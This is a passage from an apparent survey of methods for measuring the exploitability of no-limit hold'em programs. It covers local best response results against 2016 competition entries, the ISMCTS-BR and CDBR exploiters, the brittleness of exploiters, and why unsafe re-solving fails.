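Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR against three strategies that ignore their cards. One always calls, one calls half the time and otherwise raises at random, and one picks a random legal action. The table gives LBR's winnings in big blinds per hand. When LBR used its actions only on the turn and river, it checked and called before then.

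| LBR's actions | Rounds | Always call | Half call, half raise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Fold, call | Turn and river | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | All | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | Turn and river | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

Always-call is exploitable for about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won almost all of that when it waited until the turn to bet, but only 34 when it could bet from the start. Against a player who never folds, LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, which is often too early.

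A hand might have a 55 per cent chance of winning before the flop that will become either 90 or 20 per cent by the river, with equal probability. Going all-in at once earns $(0.55 - 0.45) \times 200 = 20$ big blinds. Waiting for the river and going all-in only if the chance is 90 per cent earns half of $0.8 \times 200$, or 80 big blinds, ignoring the small pot in the other case. LBR's formula gives no value to waiting because it assumes that nobody will bet later.

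When LBR could only fold or call, it won nothing from always-call, because both players called everything and each won half the showdowns. The random strategy lost the most, partly because it can only fold or call against an all-in bet, so it folds half of its hands, including many that would have won.

### The 2016 competition

The 2016 competition had 11 entrants in heads-up no-limit hold'em. It ranked them by total bankroll and by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the program with the worst results against the remaining programs.

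Baby Tartanian8, from Carnegie Mellon University, won the bankroll ranking, but the organisers at first mistakenly placed it third in the runoff. Waugh (2016), one of the organisers, explains in his August correction, *ACPC 2016*, that the extra matches between the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards. He had generated 64-bit random seeds for a dealing program that expected 32-bit ones. After new matches, the order was Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1, which Waugh called statistically significant.

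The margins between Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1 were small, all under 24 mbb/h. Slumbot lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 12 ± 10 mbb/h, and Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17 ± 14 mbb/h.

Lisý and Bowling asked the designers of all three programs to take part. Only the designers of Slumbot and Act1 could do so before the paper's deadline, so the tests covered the programs that finished second and third in 2016 but not the winner. Lisý and Bowling also tested two older programs from their own university, Hyperborean 2013 and Hyperborean 2014. According to the results page of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, Hyperborean, Slumbot and Prelude were too close to separate statistically in the 2014 runoff.

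Lisý and Bowling expected Baby Tartanian8 to be highly exploitable because of how its designers had compressed it. Brown and Sandholm (2016) report in *Baby Tartanian8* that the strategy took about two million core-hours to compute and 16 terabytes to store, but the competition allowed only 200 gigabytes. To fit, they "purified" the strategy so that after the pre-flop round it always takes the same action in a given situation. They kept the pre-flop probabilities, which need only 170 kilobytes.

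Purification can reveal a lot to an opponent. Suppose the original strategy bluffs 30 per cent of the time with each of several weak hands and otherwise checks. The purified strategy always checks them, so an opponent who knows it can safely fold to every bet in that position. Brown and Sandholm did not purify the pre-flop strategy, partly to make this kind of exploitation harder. They believed that the program played as well as an expert professional, based on its results in the competition and against people. Neither set of results tests whether an opponent who knew the strategy could beat it, and Lisý and Bowling's expectation remained a guess.

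The competition's time limit also prevented Baby Tartanian8 from doing any elaborate calculation during play, according to *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* (2016), a news release from SDSC, the supercomputing centre where the program's strategy was computed.

### What LBR won from the competition programs

Each test consisted of 2 × 50,000 duplicate hands, in which both sides played each deal from both seats. Lisý and Bowling varied the actions that LBR could consider and the rounds in which it could use them. In all other rounds LBR checked or called. The largest set of actions, "56 bets", contains all-in and 55 sizes relative to the pot, which increase in steps of 15 per cent from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot. "Own bets" means the sizes in the program's own abstraction.

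The flop-only row comes from *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*. In that test LBR could use the 56 bets on the flop but could only fold or call on the turn and river. The figures are LBR's winnings in mbb/h.

| LBR's actions | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold, call | Turn and river | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | – |
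| Fold, call, pot, all-in | Turn and river | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Own bets | Turn and river | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 bets | All | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | Flop only | – | 983 ± 95 | 1,227 ± 79 | 847 ± 78 |
| 56 bets | Turn and river | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes on the turn and river, it won between 3,302 and 5,062 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling concluded with 97.5 per cent confidence that each of the four programs was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h, over four times the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by folding every hand.

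When LBR could only fold or call, it won at least 400 mbb/h from each program, just by choosing well when to fold. Most of the rest of its winnings came from a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet on the last two rounds. Allowing these bets raised its win rate against Slumbot from 496 to 4,020 mbb/h.

The competition margins were more than a hundred times smaller than these losses. Both results can hold because the programs had much the same weaknesses and did not look for each other's mistakes. Each played a fixed strategy, computed in advance against an imagined equilibrium player. An opponent who knows a program's exact strategy can instead call until the pot is large and then bet wherever the program folds or calls too often.

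The order of the programs also changes. Slumbot finished above Act1 in the competition, but LBR's best result was 4,020 mbb/h against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* describes the two programs as statistically indistinguishable in direct play and puts Act1 about 1,300 mbb/h ahead on LBR. The lead is 1,423 mbb/h when LBR has the two bets and 461 when it has all 56 on the turn and river. But when LBR can use all 56 bets from the start, Act1 loses more than three times as much as Slumbot. LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they do not establish which program is more exploitable.

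The results apply to the versions that Lisý and Bowling tested. Jackson kept improving Slumbot, and other programs improved too. In the 2017 runoff, according to the organisers' notice *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, Slumbot lost 107 mbb/h on average to the programs ranked above it. Researchers have since tested later versions of Slumbot with stronger exploiters, and the next section describes the results.

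### Separating card errors from betting errors

Card abstraction and betting abstraction both cause errors in a normal match, but researchers can test them separately by limiting the actions LBR may use. If LBR uses only bets from the program's own abstraction, the program never has to translate a bet. If the program is also as well converged as Lisý and Bowling judged, its losses must come from merging hands in the card abstraction.

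Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/h when LBR used only Hyperborean's own bet sizes and 4,675 when LBR had all 56 bets, so LBR gained nothing from unfamiliar sizes. Against Hyperborean 2013, the 56 bets added about 320 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling did not know the exact bet sizes in Slumbot and Act1, but such programs almost always include the pot-sized bet and all-in. With only those two bets, LBR won 4,020 mbb/h against Slumbot and 2,597 against Act1. Lisý and Bowling therefore attributed most of the exploitability they found to card abstraction.

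They checked the other half of the argument with Full Cards, the four-action program from the first section. Solving it took almost two terabytes of memory and about 14 processor-years, even with stacks of only 100 big blinds.

| Opponent of Full Cards | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Full best response using the program's own four actions | 90 |
| LBR, fold and call, all rounds | −424 ± 37 |
| LBR, the program's own four actions, turn and river | −536 ± 87 |
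| LBR, 56 bets, flop only | 1,008 ± 68 |
| LBR, 56 bets, all rounds | 1,607 ± 76 |
| LBR, 56 bets, turn and river | 2,403 ± 87 |

Within its own four actions, Full Cards can lose at most 90 mbb/h. Outside them, it lost 2,403 mbb/h to LBR. Since the program distinguishes every hand, nearly all of that loss comes from the way it translates bets. It used the simplest rule, which always maps a given bet to the same size in the small game. Choosing at random between the neighbouring sizes reduced the loss slightly, to 1,981 ± 224 mbb/h. Even when limited to the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in, LBR still won 1,849 mbb/h.

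The claim that card abstraction matters more than betting abstraction holds for the Hyperborean programs, which grouped their cards and had a wider choice of bets, but not for Full Cards. Full Cards used all its memory on the cards, and its betting errors alone lost more than three times as much as folding every hand would. Both figures also include only the errors LBR can detect. An exploiter that planned several bets ahead might find larger translation errors in Hyperborean than LBR did.

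Reducing either error uses memory that could go toward reducing the other, so a designer who reduces one tends to increase the other. Lisý and Bowling concluded that a program would need a substantially different approach to come close to equilibrium in the full game.

### Why more options sometimes find less

A best responder never does worse with more actions to choose from, since it can ignore the useless ones, but LBR can. It won 619 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2013 when it could fold, call or make any of 56 bets in every round, and 1,048 when it could only fold or call. Timbers and colleagues pointed out this oddity in the 2020 version of their paper.

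The cause is LBR's failure to account for later betting, which also cost it money against always-call. Its formula values a check at $wP$, which can never be more than the pot. A bet that makes the program fold every time is worth the whole pot, so LBR always prefers it to a check, however much it could win by waiting. Suppose the pot is 2 big blinds on the flop and LBR has an even chance of winning. It values a check at 1 big blind. It values a large bet at 1.8 if the bet makes the program fold 90 per cent of its hands and breaks even against the rest. If checking would have won LBR an average of 5 big blinds through the program's mistakes on the turn and river, then the extra option has cost it 3.2.

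If LBR must call before the turn, it can't make this mistake. The pot also tends to be larger when it starts to bet, so LBR wins more from each error in the program's strategy. Against Hyperborean 2013, waiting raised LBR's winnings from 619 to 5,062 mbb/h. Waiting also makes LBR call large bets on the flop with hands that a good player would fold, but against the programs with card abstraction, its later winnings far exceeded the losses from these calls.

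LBR's assumption that nobody bets again fits some opponents better than others. Timbers and colleagues compared LBR with exact exploitability for the simple strategies in limit hold'em. LBR found 99 per cent of the possible winnings against always-call, which behaves exactly as LBR's formula assumes, but only 65 per cent against a player who acts at random.

In a later example, the action set even changed the sign of the result. In 2020, *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* reported three LBR tests of its neural-network program, trained on the game with four actions. The figures are LBR's average result per hand.

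| LBR's actions | LBR's result |
|---|---|
| Fold and call, all rounds | 46 ± 26 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in, all rounds | −519 ± 81 |
| Fold and call for two rounds, then fold, call, pot, all-in | −867 ± 87 |

LBR found a weakness only in the test where it could not bet. Timbers and colleagues (2022) cite the spread of results, from −867 to 46 mbb/h, as evidence that LBR is sensitive to its settings. Their unit may be wrong, though that would not change the sign of any result. The 2020 paper gives its results in chips, and if the big blind was 100 chips, as in the competition, the range is from −8,670 to 460 mbb/h.

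Because every setting gives a valid lower bound, a researcher can run several and keep the largest. Choosing the largest of several noisy estimates overstates the bound slightly, but in Lisý and Bowling's tests the confidence intervals extend only about 50 to 160 mbb/h on either side of each estimate, while the results from different settings differ by thousands.

### What it means when the exploiter loses

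An exploiter that loses to a program gives no useful bound on the program's exploitability, and its result can be misleading. LBR loses 536 mbb/h to Full Cards when limited to that program's own four actions, but the best response with the same actions wins 90 mbb/h. Once LBR can use other bets, it wins 2,403 mbb/h.

A loss of 536 is also no better evidence than a loss of 50 that a program is close to equilibrium. In this setting LBR always calls until the turn, however weak its hand, so a program that bets heavily before then will win more from it without being any less exploitable.

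Before any training, the neural-network program of 2020 lost 704 chips per hand to LBR with four actions and 230 to the version that waits two rounds. After one hour of training, it beat them by 561 and 427 chips per hand. Its final margin over four-action LBR was 519 ± 81, no better than after the first hour, although the longest run in the paper lasted 18 days.

Lisý and Bowling suggested that a strategy that does substantially better against LBR is likely to be closer to equilibrium. Some results support this. All four competition programs lost at least 2,597 mbb/h when LBR had a pot-sized bet and all-in on the turn and river, so a program that beats LBR in that test has at least avoided the crude card errors of the older designs. DeepStack, which computes its strategy during play, beat LBR in every setting its designers tried, as a later section describes. But Full Cards also beat LBR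 when LBR had those two bets, and it was still exploitable for more than 2,400 mbb/h, because the test detects only the mistakes that LBR can exploit with the actions it is given.

Researchers still report LBR results. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions*, trained a neural network for four days without card abstraction or a fixed list of bets. Over 900,000 hands it was level with a much later version of Slumbot, at 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h. LBR lost about 1,623 ± 159 mbb/h to the network when it checked and called for the first two rounds and then chose among fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. The network chose its own bet sizes during training and has no translation step, so it should not have the particular weakness of Full Cards. This is a reason to expect better replies to unusual bets, but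 the test did not check them because LBR made no such bets.

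## Best responses found by learning and by deeper search

Since 2016, researchers have built two exploiters that, unlike LBR, take later betting into account. ISMCTS-BR learns from many practice hands how much each position is worth against one particular program. Continual depth-limited best response (CDBR) searches several actions ahead and assumes that both players play perfectly after that. Against the same version of Slumbot, ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/h and CDBR won 1,774. LBR won more, 4,020 mbb/h, but it played against Slumbot's 2016 competition entry, which used a different strategy.

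### Why a fixed opponent makes the problem easier

A blackjack dealer follows the house rules whatever the player does, so a player can find the best way to play by trial and error. Similarly, when a poker program's strategy is fixed, its opponent can treat its actions as chance events with set probabilities, like the deal of the cards. The opponent then faces a single-player problem of a kind that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and observing the rewards, can solve. Timbers and colleagues point out that the best strategy in this problem is exactly a best response to the program's strategy.

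Let $s$ be everything the responder can see, which is their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. The value of taking action $a$ there is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_h \pi(h \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') \;\middle|\; h, a\right]$$

where $h$ runs over the program's possible hands, $\pi(h \mid s)$ is the program's range, and $s'$ is the next position in which the responder has to act. If the hand ends first, the chips won or lost take the place of the maximum.

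The range depends on the cards and the program's own action probabilities, not on the responder's strategy, so the value of each action stays the same throughout training. In self-play, both players keep changing, so a bluff that worked earlier may stop working.

The formula includes a maximum that LBR lacks. This maximum credits a call with the profitable bets that may follow it, so a learner can discover on its own that waiting is profitable against a player who always calls. Lisý and Bowling had to build that into LBR by hand. No computer can store $Q$ for 10^160 decision points, so the learner trains a neural network to estimate it.

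### How ISMCTS-BR works

Timbers and colleagues adapted the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, to create ISMCTS-BR (information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response). Before each action, ISMCTS-BR runs many simulations of how the hand might continue.

Each simulation starts by drawing a hand for the program from its exact range. The simulation then plays forward. On the program's turns, it takes an action from the program's actual strategy. On the exploiter's turns, it takes the action with the highest score

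$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of that action in the simulations so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the action was taken there, $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the action, and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose after 100 simulations a call has averaged 1.0 over 90 tries and an all-in bet has averaged 0.8 over 10, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $c = 1$, the call scores about 1.07 and the all-in bet about 1.16, so the next simulation tries the bet. If the bet keeps doing worse, its bonus shrinks with each try and the search goes back to calling.

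When a simulation reaches a position the search has not visited, the network estimates its value and the simulation stops. If the hand ends first, the simulation uses the actual result. The search then updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, ISMCTS-BR chooses its action based on how often the search tried each one.

The hands that ISMCTS-BR plays also train the network. If $z$ is the result of a hand, $v$ the network's prediction, $\rho$ the share of simulations that tried each action and $p$ the network's own action probabilities, training reduces

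$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \rho(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The network therefore learns to predict both the outcome and the conclusion of the search, and a better network makes the next search better.

Earlier versions of this kind of tree search did not draw the hidden cards from the correct range, so they do not converge to a best response even with unlimited simulations. For example, the strategy from the first section raises with all its strong hands and some of its weaker ones, and it has a strong hand 50 per cent of the time after a raise. A search that dealt it any hand with equal probability would give it a strong hand only 20 per cent of the time. A hand that beats only the weaker group would then seem to win 80 per cent of the time, when it would actually win half.

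Training takes a lot of compute, and the result applies to only one opponent. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play hands and four more to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, or about 200 million positions.

### Checks against strategies with known answers

Timbers and colleagues first ran ISMCTS-BR on opponents whose exact exploitability they knew. These are their limit hold'em figures, given as NashConv in mbb/h, which is twice the exploitability.

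| Strategy in limit hold'em | Exact | LBR | ISMCTS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,310 | 2,270 |
| Random | 8,800 | 5,690 | 7,960 |

LBR did slightly better against always-call, but ISMCTS-BR found 90 per cent of the available winnings against the random player.

In no-limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand from the player who calls half the time and otherwise raises. The best LBR setting had won 24.4 from the same player. The player's exact exploitability is not known, but by the same argument as for always-call, it cannot be much above 50 big blinds per hand, so ISMCTS-BR found at least 95 per cent of it. Against a player who always raises, Timbers and colleagues could show only that ISMCTS-BR found at least 77 per cent of the exploitability.

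These opponents are easy to learn because they ignore their cards. For a harder test, Timbers and colleagues ran CFR+ for only ten passes in seven small games, so that the strategies responded to the game but still made mistakes. The games were versions of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, and Scotland Yard, a pursuit game on a map. ISMCTS-BR won between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of what an exact best response would win.

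It is much harder to check how close ISMCTS-BR comes to a best response against a full-scale hold'em program such as Slumbot. These tests do not show it, because every no-limit opponent in them with a known best-response value ignored its cards.

### CDBR: searching against a known strategy

CDBR needs no training for each new opponent. To compute it, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, adapted the kind of search that DeepStack uses. The search solves the next few actions and uses a value function for everything after them. The value function takes the public cards, the betting and both players' ranges, and estimates what each hand would earn if both players continued with equilibrium play.

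CDBR makes one main change. Inside the part of the game that it is solving, the opponent must follow the strategy of the program under test. Let $T_1$ be the part of the game before the first depth limit, $\sigma_2^F$ the program's fixed strategy and $V$ the value function. CDBR begins with

$$\arg\max_{\sigma_1}\; u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2^F)^{T_1}_V$$

which is the strategy that wins the most against the program up to the limit, counting the value function's estimate for whatever follows. It then keeps its own strategy for $T_1$, adds the next part of the game and solves that in the same way, and continues until the hand ends. At each step CDBR can calculate the program's range exactly, so it doesn't need the extra safeguards that ordinary search programs use against an opponent whose range they can only assume.

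CDBR would find the exact best response if its value function reflected the program's actual mistakes, but that would require training a separate value function for every opponent. Milec and colleagues instead used one function that assumes perfect play, which lets CDBR respond to a previously unseen strategy during play.

This choice also gives CDBR a guarantee that LBR lacks. With an exact value function, CDBR never earns less than the value of the game:

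1. Before the first depth limit, CDBR could play an equilibrium strategy, which earns at least the value of the game even if the opponent plays perfectly afterwards. CDBR picks the best strategy available, so it expects at least as much.
2. When the limit moves further down, the real program replaces the perfect opponent in the part of the game that CDBR has just added. CDBR could keep to equilibrium play there, and an imperfect opponent cannot do better against it than a perfect one.
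3. The same argument applies at every later step until the end of the hand.

Errors in the value function and in the solving reduce the guaranteed amount. Milec and colleagues tested LBR and CDBR in Leduc hold'em against strategies from the early passes of CFR. LBR no longer made a profit against the strategy from 34 passes, and it did worse against later ones. CDBR, using an exact value function, never made a loss. The guarantee is weaker in no-limit hold'em because CDBR chose from only four actions there, and an equilibrium strategy may need others.

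Searching deeper usually improves CDBR's result, but it can also make it worse. Suppose an exploiter can choose between two lines of play. The program makes a mistake worth 2 big blinds after two actions on line A, and one worth 10 after three actions on line B. A search one action deep reaches neither mistake, so the exploiter may happen to choose B and find the larger one later. A search two actions deep reaches only the mistake on A, so the exploiter chooses A. A search three actions deep reaches both, so the exploiter chooses B. Milec and colleagues found this kind of irregularity in their experiments.

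They also compared CDBR's results against random players in small games with the published results for ISMCTS-BR. The table shows each method's gain as a percentage of an exact best response's gain, with CDBR looking one, three or five actions ahead. The last column is for the equilibrium strategy that does best against the random player.

| Game | ISMCTS-BR | CDBR, 1 | CDBR, 3 | CDBR, 5 | Best equilibrium |
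|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 98 | 74.4 | 96 | 97.1 | 32.6 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 | 77.1 |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95 | 93.5 | 100 | 100 | 50.4 |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97 | 90.7 | 100 | 100 | 45.9 |

Even the most profitable equilibrium strategy in Leduc wins only a third as much against a random player as a best response would. A strong program that plays near equilibrium can therefore beat a very weak one by a modest margin, which would not measure how weak the loser is.

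### Three exploiters against one Slumbot

Eric Jackson helped Timbers and colleagues run ISMCTS-BR against Slumbot. He supplied data files for Slumbot 2016, which they used with his current code and a new configuration that he believed best matched the 2016 program. Milec and colleagues later received the same strategy from Jackson and ran CDBR and LBR against it. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024) published all three results in a short conference paper with the same title as their earlier one. Each exploiter could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in.

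| Exploiter | Winnings from Slumbot (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| ISMCTS-BR | 1,259 (no interval published) |
| LBR | 1,388 ± 150 |
| CDBR | 1,774 ± 137 |

LBR, CDBR and ISMCTS-BR all won more than the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by folding every hand. CDBR won 386 mbb/h more than LBR, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 200 mbb/h on the difference, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. ISMCTS-BR's result falls inside the interval for LBR, and the two are too close to rank.

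The figures also show that ISMCTS-BR did not find a best response. It had the same four actions as CDBR and played against the same strategy, but won about 500 mbb/h less. Milec and colleagues note that the gap is statistically significant if Timbers and colleagues played more than 50,000 hands, a number that the ISMCTS-BR paper does not give. CDBR's winnings are also only a lower bound on exploitability, and none of these tests measured what an opponent could gain with other bet sizes.

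The results are hard to reconcile with the 2016 test unless the two Slumbots differ, and Jackson confirmed to Milec and colleagues that their copy of the strategy was not the one Lisý and Bowling had tested. In 2016, LBR won 4,020 mbb/h when it checked and called for two rounds and then used the same four actions. When Milec and colleagues applied the two-round restriction to LBR, it no longer helped, so they reported LBR's result without it.

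Before this was known, Timbers and colleagues compared ISMCTS-BR's 1,259 with LBR's 2016 figures. It was higher than the 522 and 763 LBR won when it could act freely in every round, but far lower than what LBR won after waiting. They concluded that LBR's success had depended on tuning by people who knew poker. In the rerun, however, LBR did about as well as ISMCTS-BR against the same copy of Slumbot without any instruction to wait, which supports a different reading of part of that comparison.

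Nobody has published an explanation of what changed between the two strategies. LBR's waiting tactic works when a program makes large mistakes on the turn and river, so the newer copy may make smaller ones there. It may also win more from an opponent who calls with weak hands early on. The estimate for the program that played in the 2016 competition is still at least 4,020 mbb/h, and the estimate for the copy that Jackson supplied later is at least 1,774.

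### What training reveals about a weakness

Training an exploiter shows how hard a weakness is to find, which exploitability alone doesn't measure. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues trained ISMCTS-BR against a player who always folds and against a strategy from seven passes of CFR+. The two have almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the CFR+ strategy was harder for ISMCTS-BR to exploit during training. Beating it requires different actions with different cards, while betting every time is enough to beat the player who always folds.

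The hands that the exploiter wins can also help a designer find and repair the program's mistakes. Because the method uses no poker knowledge beyond the rules, it works in other games. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used a simpler form of reinforcement learning to test Solly, their program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about digits in hidden hands. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat of a three-player version against saved copies of Solly. The exploiters won about 1 unit per round from an early copy and about 0.25 from later ones. A network with layers four times as large did no better, but Dewey and colleagues still treat the result as a lower bound.

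That caution is reasonable, because a learner can stop improving long before it reaches a best response. Timbers and colleagues trained two Go programs by AlphaZero's method and tested both. The weaker program won only 23 per cent of its games against the stronger, but the exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, won about 20 per cent of games against the weaker and about 40 per cent against the stronger. They then gave the exploiter an easier start by training it against a Go program that ran one simulation per move and gradually raising this to 800. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90 per cent. The programs were no weaker than before, so the first round of training had missed most of their exploitable weaknesses.

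A learned exploiter could also miss weaknesses in a poker program. Its network starts with no information about the opponent, and if a weakness appears only after a particular sequence of bets, the search may rarely reach it. A low result may therefore mean either that the program is strong or that the exploiter was trained too briefly.

### Access to the program's strategy

Like LBR, both newer exploiters need the probability of each action for every hand that the program might hold. Slumbot suits them because it looks up its actions in a strategy computed in advance. A program that computes its strategy during play could have to run a separate search for every simulated turn. If each search took a second and each simulated hand included two searches, the exploiter would need more than 16 minutes to run 500 simulations for a single decision.

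Timbers and colleagues suggest training another network to imitate a slow program and using the imitation in the exploiter's search. If the designers share only the program's chosen actions, the exploiter can estimate the probabilities by querying the program repeatedly, as in some of the 2016 LBR tests. An inaccurate imitation makes the exploiter play worse, but its winnings are a valid lower bound on the program's exploitability if it plays the final hands against the real program. In the Go tests, for example, the exploiter's search used only the opponent's neural network. The exploiter then played against the full opponent, which also ran 800 simulations per move.

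ISMCTS-BR also requires the opponent to have few enough possible hidden states to handle exactly. Hold'em meets this requirement, with only 1,225 possible opposing hands, but the method can't be used in games with much more hidden information.

### Why exploiters are themselves easy to beat

Milec and colleagues call both ISMCTS-BR and CDBR extremely brittle. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates why. Against an opponent who plays rock 34 per cent of the time and the other two options 33 per cent each, the best response is to play paper every time, which wins 0.01 per game on average. An opponent who notices can play scissors every time and win every game. Similarly, many actions earn nearly the same against a program close to equilibrium, and a best response always plays whichever earns slightly more.

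Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built opponents for Leduc hold'em with a one-chip ante by making small changes to equilibrium play at every decision. A best responder won between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand against these opponents. The best response to the mildest opponent in their comparison was itself exploitable for 3.01 chips per hand, about half the maximum possible in the game.

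Li and Huang also tested an opponent that made mistakes on purpose, then switched to a best response once the exploiting program had adapted to those mistakes. A program with no limit on its own exploitability lost 1.25 chips per hand. When they calculated the exact exploitability of each new strategy before using it and rejected any above 0.15 chips, the loss fell to 0.009 chips per hand.

A restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced for poker, reduces the risk by preparing for two opponents at once. With probability $p$ the opponent follows the fixed strategy, and otherwise it plays freely. Suppose the resulting strategy earns $G$ more than the value of the game $v$ against the fixed strategy, and is exploitable for $E$. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least $v$ in both cases, so the restricted response must do at least as well on average:

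$$p\,(v+G) + (1-p)\,(v-E) \ge v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,G$$

At $p = 0.5$, the strategy can lose no more than it gains. Milec and colleagues built a version for depth-limited search, and in Leduc its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain. Against one opponent that called too often, Li and Huang's restricted response at $p = 0.5$ had 46 per cent of the best response's gain and 6 per cent of its exploitability.

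Brittleness does not weaken a lower bound, because the program under test never changes its strategy, but it does limit what the Slumbot figures mean for actual play. An opponent who copied CDBR to try to win 1,774 mbb/h from Slumbot would risk heavy losses if Slumbot's strategy differed from the one CDBR had responded to. LBR's waiting tactic, which worked very well in 2016 but did not help against the later copy, is a mild example.

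### Exploiters published in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on exploiters has mostly used games small enough to check exactly. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a program to exploit many kinds of flawed opponents while holding its own against equilibrium play. The researchers tested it in Leduc hold'em and in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, and its gains came against strategies they had written by hand. Li and Huang's method needs an exact best response at every check, and they leave an approximate version that would work in full-size poker to future research. They also cite a 2025 study by Milec, Kovařík and Lisý on adapting to opponents beyond the depth limit, the part of the game where CDBR assumes perfect play.

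Learned exploiters have also played full no-limit hold'em. In 2021, Xu, Chen and Chen built one by combining reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search over neural networks. Milec and colleagues wanted to compare their own method with it, but the 2021 paper does not describe the exploiter's opponents in enough detail, and they received no reply from the researchers.

Researchers still use LBR to test new no-limit programs despite its weaknesses. Kubíček and Lisý helped design CDBR, but they and Sandholm chose LBR to test the network in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*. Testing each saved version of the network took about 12 processor-hours with LBR and about 120 with matches against Slumbot.

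## What the convergence theorems prove about programs that search during play

DeepStack and the strongest no-limit programs after it work out much of their strategy during play, which makes them slow to test with exploiters such as ISMCTS-BR. Their designers also offer theorems that set an upper bound on how exploitable such a program can be. The bound approaches zero as the program searches longer and its value function becomes more accurate. For full no-limit hold'em, however, the bound is far higher than the most a player could lose, and none of the programs met all the theorems' conditions.

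### Why a program cannot solve the rest of a hand alone

A chess program can look for the best move without considering how the position arose. In poker, the best reply to a bet depends on which hands the opponent would have bet, and that depends on what the opponent could have earned by playing those hands differently.

Milec and colleagues show the problem with a variant of matching pennies. A guesser chooses between the standard game and a version of their own. A hider, who doesn't know which game it is, puts down a coin showing heads or tails. The guesser then guesses without seeing the coin. The table gives the guesser's winnings, with $x$ for the probability that the hider plays heads.

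| Guesser's choices | Hider plays heads | Hider plays tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game, guess heads | 2 | 0 | $2x$ |
| Standard game, guess tails | 0 | 1 | $1-x$ |
| Own version, guess heads | 1 | 2 | $2-x$ |
| Own version, guess tails | 2 | −1 | $3x-1$ |

In equilibrium the hider plays heads two thirds of the time. Guessing heads then earns the guesser 4/3 in either game, which is more than guessing tails earns. The guesser picks their own version two thirds of the time and always guesses heads.

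Suppose the hider is a program that has solved the guesser's first move and now searches again to choose between heads and tails. The obvious method, called unsafe re-solving, treats the guesser's range from the first solution as a fact, here one third standard game and two thirds own version. For any $x$ between 1/3 and 3/4, the guesser's best guess is heads in both games, so the program expects to pay

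$$\tfrac13 \cdot 2x + \tfrac23\,(2-x) = \tfrac43$$

The $x$ cancels, and the search can return any probability of heads from 1/3 to 3/4. But the guesser can change the range. If the program plays heads a third of the time, a guesser who always picks their own version wins 5/3. If it plays heads three quarters of the time, a guesser who always picks the standard game wins 3/2. Searching for longer doesn't help, because all these strategies are already exact solutions to the problem the search solves.

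Small errors in the range can also make the program choose the same action every time. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the poker program ReBeL, shows this with a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40 per cent of the time each and scissors 20 per cent. If a solver has the first player choosing rock 40.01 per cent of the time, paper 39.99 per cent and scissors 20 per cent, an unsafe search for the second player returns paper every time. An opponent who expects this plays scissors and wins the doubled stakes every time.

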